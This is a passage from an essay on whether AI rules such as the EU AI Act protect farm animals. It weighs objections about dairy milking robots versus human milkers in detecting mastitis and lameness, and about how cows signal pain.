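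### Whether AI rules protect animals

*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) sets out a framework of the ways AI can harm animals, intended partly as a basis for regulation. When the philosopher Leonie Bossert later reminded them of AI's potential benefits, Coghlan and Parker replied that a focus on harms can inform some of our strongest duties to animals. That focus seems right for regulators, who can more easily forbid a harm than require a benefit.

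AI rules have so far done little with such ideas. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so a cow that died because of faulty software would presumably count as damaged property. The Act doesn't list livestock monitoring as a high-risk use. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice does include "non-human welfare" among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should consider, but it was written for general-purpose AI models rather than for systems that detect mastitis.

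*Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026), which sets out a scenario for 2032, recommends that policymakers create ethical guidelines for AI in the sector. Guidelines might help, but the most important duties may belong in animal welfare law. A legal requirement that a person look at every cow each day would apply whether a farm used AI, simple threshold alerts or no sensors.

### Milkers also missed a lot

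One could object that requiring lists, audits and monthly inspections holds machines to a standard that people never met, since milkers also miss cases of mastitis and lameness. If a robot with sensors does as well as milkers overall, it seems unfair to add checks that nobody required before.

The objection is right that robots shouldn't have to match an ideal milker, but people and sensors tend to miss things in different ways. A person may notice at a later milking what they missed at an earlier one, while a sensor never finds a problem it doesn't measure. Suppose a milker has a one-in-five chance of noticing a cut on a cow's leg at any given milking. Over ten milkings, which takes five days, the chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This somewhat overstates the milker's chance, because a person who overlooks something once is likely to overlook it again, but repeated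 milkings can still make detection likely. A robot without a camera has no chance of seeing the cut at any milking, and the same is true on every farm that uses the same model.

### Cows report through their behaviour

Another objection is that cows do report harm. A cow who stays away from the robot may be lame, and one who stops eating or kicks off the cups also gives information. Werkheiser even says that people silence an animal when they ignore signs of her pain because responding would be inconvenient.

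Cows give useful but often ambiguous signals. Dawkins notes that cows' eye temperature dropped both when they were held for hoof trimming and when they got very tasty food. A missed milking is just as hard to interpret, since the cause may be a sore foot or only a long queue.

A patient who gets no answer can press the call button again, describe the pain or complain to somebody else, but a cow can only keep behaving like a sick cow. If the farmer has decided that she is lazy, her next missed milking will look like more laziness.
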